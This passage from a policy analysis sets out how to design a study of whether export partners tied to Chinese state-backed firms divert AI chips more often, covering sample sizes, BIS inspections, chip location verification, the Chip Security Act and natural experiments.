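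The number of checks depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the diversion rates in the two groups, then approximately:

checks per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

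The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. The table compares sample sizes like these with the 1,840 checks BIS made in fiscal 2025.

| Rate without ties | Rate with ties | Checks per group | Years needed if all checks were random | Years needed if one in ten were random |
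|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 2.5 | 25 |

Ties double the risk in each of the last three rows, but the doubling is much harder to detect when diversion is rare. If the diversion rate is 1% without ties and 2% with them, 435 checks per group would find about four diverters in the group without ties and nine in the group with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

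BIS could carry out the 870 checks in the second row. Each pair of agents it sends abroad makes 25 to 30 checks a week, so one pair would need roughly 30 to 35 weeks of visits. Random checks would send agents to many harmless companies, which is a drawback for an agency with a small budget. BIS could reduce the waste by choosing at random only among partners with goods worth diverting, and by grouping visits by country.

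The study would need larger samples if inspectors miss some diversion. If they catch only half of it in both groups, true rates of 5% and 10% would appear as 2.5% and 5%, and the study would need about 905 checks per group instead of 435. Repeat visits to the same partners add less information than visits to new ones. If inspectors visited each partner once a year for three years, and the correlation between one year's result and another's were 0.5, the study would need twice as many checks as it would if each visit were to a new partner.

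There may also be too few partners to test the link, since only dozens of companies licensed to receive advanced AI chips could have ties to Chinese state-backed firms. BIS would then have to include machine tools, sensors and other goods, and assume that ties are linked to diversion in a similar way for all of them. The licence requirement of November 2026 should help over time, because it will bring most new buyers of advanced chips in Malaysia and its neighbours into BIS's files.

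Unverified checks could still ruin the comparison. About 14% of BIS's Russia and Belarus checks were unverified. At that rate, about 60 of the 435 partners in each group would have no clear result, which is more than the difference of about 22 diverters that the study is meant to detect. A random sample would probably contain fewer shell companies than a targeted one, but BIS would still have to return to partners that refused a visit or could not account for their goods.

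Partners chosen at random may still have warning of a visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company with enough warning can move incriminating items before auditors arrive, and argues for random or short-notice inspections of AI chips. Complete surprise may be impossible, but BIS could make the licence conditional on partners accepting visits at a few days' notice. Inspectors could then choose a few machines on the spot and ask staff to turn them on.

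### How chips can report their location

Location verification would let a government or chipmaker check many more machines than inspectors can visit. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a computer at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

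A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay a signal from a chip next door. A smuggler can slow an answer down but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. But the smuggler could have another machine in Malaysia answer for the chip. To prevent this, the chip can sign each answer with a secret key that never leaves it.

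Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it combines communication delays with telemetry, the automatic reports that servers send about their condition. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. By then it covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, a modest number given that Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

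The new requirement does not appear to cover other buyers, such as distributors, although several of the known schemes relied on them. A study using these reports should therefore compare tied neoclouds with untied ones. Comparing neoclouds that have the tool with distributors that lack it would confuse the effect of ties with that of monitoring.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban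 Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on December 3.

A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would add requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week.

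The study's data would depend heavily on what the bill requires. Under the committee's March version of the bill, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location signal or a periodic inspection. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. Attestations would add little, for the same reason that end-user certificates add little.

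The March version would also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a forbidden destination, or when someone had tampered with it. Another clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This clause may be the most useful part of the bill for measuring diversion, because a complete record would let researchers sample from both honest and dishonest buyers, while failure reports alone would cover only chips that had already caused concern.

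Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS could make periodic proof of location a condition of export licences under its existing powers, without waiting for Congress. Licensed partners, the companies the study is about, would then be among the first to provide location data.

### What location reports would measure and miss

Location reports would miss a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same building, and any unlawful rental of computing power to customers in Shenzhen. Researchers would need ownership and customer records to find these cases. These cases might involve tied partners more often than others, so a study based only on location could miss the kinds of diversion for which ties matter most.

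The method should work better against replicas. A dummy server has no chip to respond, so the thousands of replicas in the Super Micro case would have produced no response, assuming the real chips had been enrolled beforehand. But chips that have not been diverted also stop responding when they are in storage, under repair or kept offline for security. If 1% of all chips have been diverted and stopped responding, and 2% of the rest have also stopped responding, about one in three unresponsive chips has been diverted. That share is too low to justify a penalty, but it is a very good reason to visit the site.

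The safest approach would be to mark silent chips as unknown and have inspectors check a random sample from each group. As with unverified inspections, researchers should not drop these chips from the data or count them all as diverted.

### Objections to location verification

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing. Fleet Intelligence already runs on a large number of chips, which is better evidence than either statement that tracking is possible in some form. But it has run mostly for customers who chose to use it, so its record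 is little evidence of how well it would work against an owner who wanted to deceive it.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. A function that only signs a short message gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts outside commands or can shut a chip down. The simpler function would be enough for the study.

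Buyers may also worry that the US government could watch what they do with their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says location signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also argues the signals would let American companies export more chips, because BIS would not have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. A rough location reveals little about a customer's work, but detailed telemetry could reveal much more, so the privacy argument holds only if companies collect no more data than they need.

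### Natural experiments

A rule change can sometimes replace a designed study if it affects some companies but not similar ones. The Affiliates Rule looks promising because it restricted a distributor 51% owned by listed parties but not one 49% owned by them. Researchers could compare what happened to the goods that independent partners sold to each kind of distributor before, during and after the rule.

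The rule lasted about six weeks. If diversion is spread evenly through the year, yearly rates of 5% and 10% would be about 0.6% and 1.2% over that period. Detecting that difference would take roughly 4,000 companies per group, but few companies are likely to have listed ownership so close to 50%. Some orders placed in October would also have arrived after the suspension began.

The rule also changed which sales were violations, so researchers would have to count an outcome defined the same way before and after the change, such as goods reaching a listed owner, and treat the legality of the sales separately.

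If BIS allows the suspension to end in January 2027, a longer test will be possible. Researchers should use ownership figures from before September 2025, because companies have since had time to sell a few shares and move just below the line. If many have moved to 49%, the companies on either side of the line will no longer be alike.

The fall in licences for SMIC and Huawei in 2025 could allow a more direct test of motive, by comparing partners linked to those two firms with partners linked to other state-backed firms. But other rules changed in the same months, including the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which affected many other Chinese buyers.

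Researchers could also look for partners that gained a state-backed owner for reasons unrelated to them, for example because a Chinese state fund bought their parent company for its European factories. Comparing each partner before and after the purchase would hold its country, business and customers roughly constant. There may be only a few such purchases, so they would suit detailed case studies better than a statistical test.

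### Results for and against the link

Suppose random inspections of 435 partners with ties and 435 without found 44 diverters in the first group and 22 in the second. The difference is about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.6 points. That would be good evidence that partners with ties divert more often, provided the difference remained among partners in the same countries, with the same goods and types of business.

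The case that ties cause diversion would be stronger if the risk rose with the strength of the tie, with majority-owned partners diverting more than those with a small state investor. Data on where the goods went would also help. If tied partners mostly sent servers to their own owners or lenders, the ties probably gave them a motive to divert. If they sold the servers to whichever broker paid most, the ties might only be a sign of weak management or easy access to Chinese buyers.

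If 24 of the tied partners and 22 of the others diverted goods, the interval would run from about −2.5 to 3.4 points. That would be evidence against a large effect, since it rules out a rise of 5 points, but it would leave open a rise of 3 points, which could still matter to an official deciding on an order of 30,000 chips. A study with only 50 partners in each group could find no significant difference even if ties doubled the risk, so its result would be weak evidence either way.

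A difference that appeared in targeted checks but not in random ones would also count against the link, since unequal scrutiny would be the simplest explanation. A lower rate among tied partners would support the argument that large, closely watched companies have too much to lose to risk diversion. But if location reports showed those partners' chips staying in place while customer records showed more unlawful rentals to China, the ties would have changed how diversion happens, but not necessarily how much of it there is.
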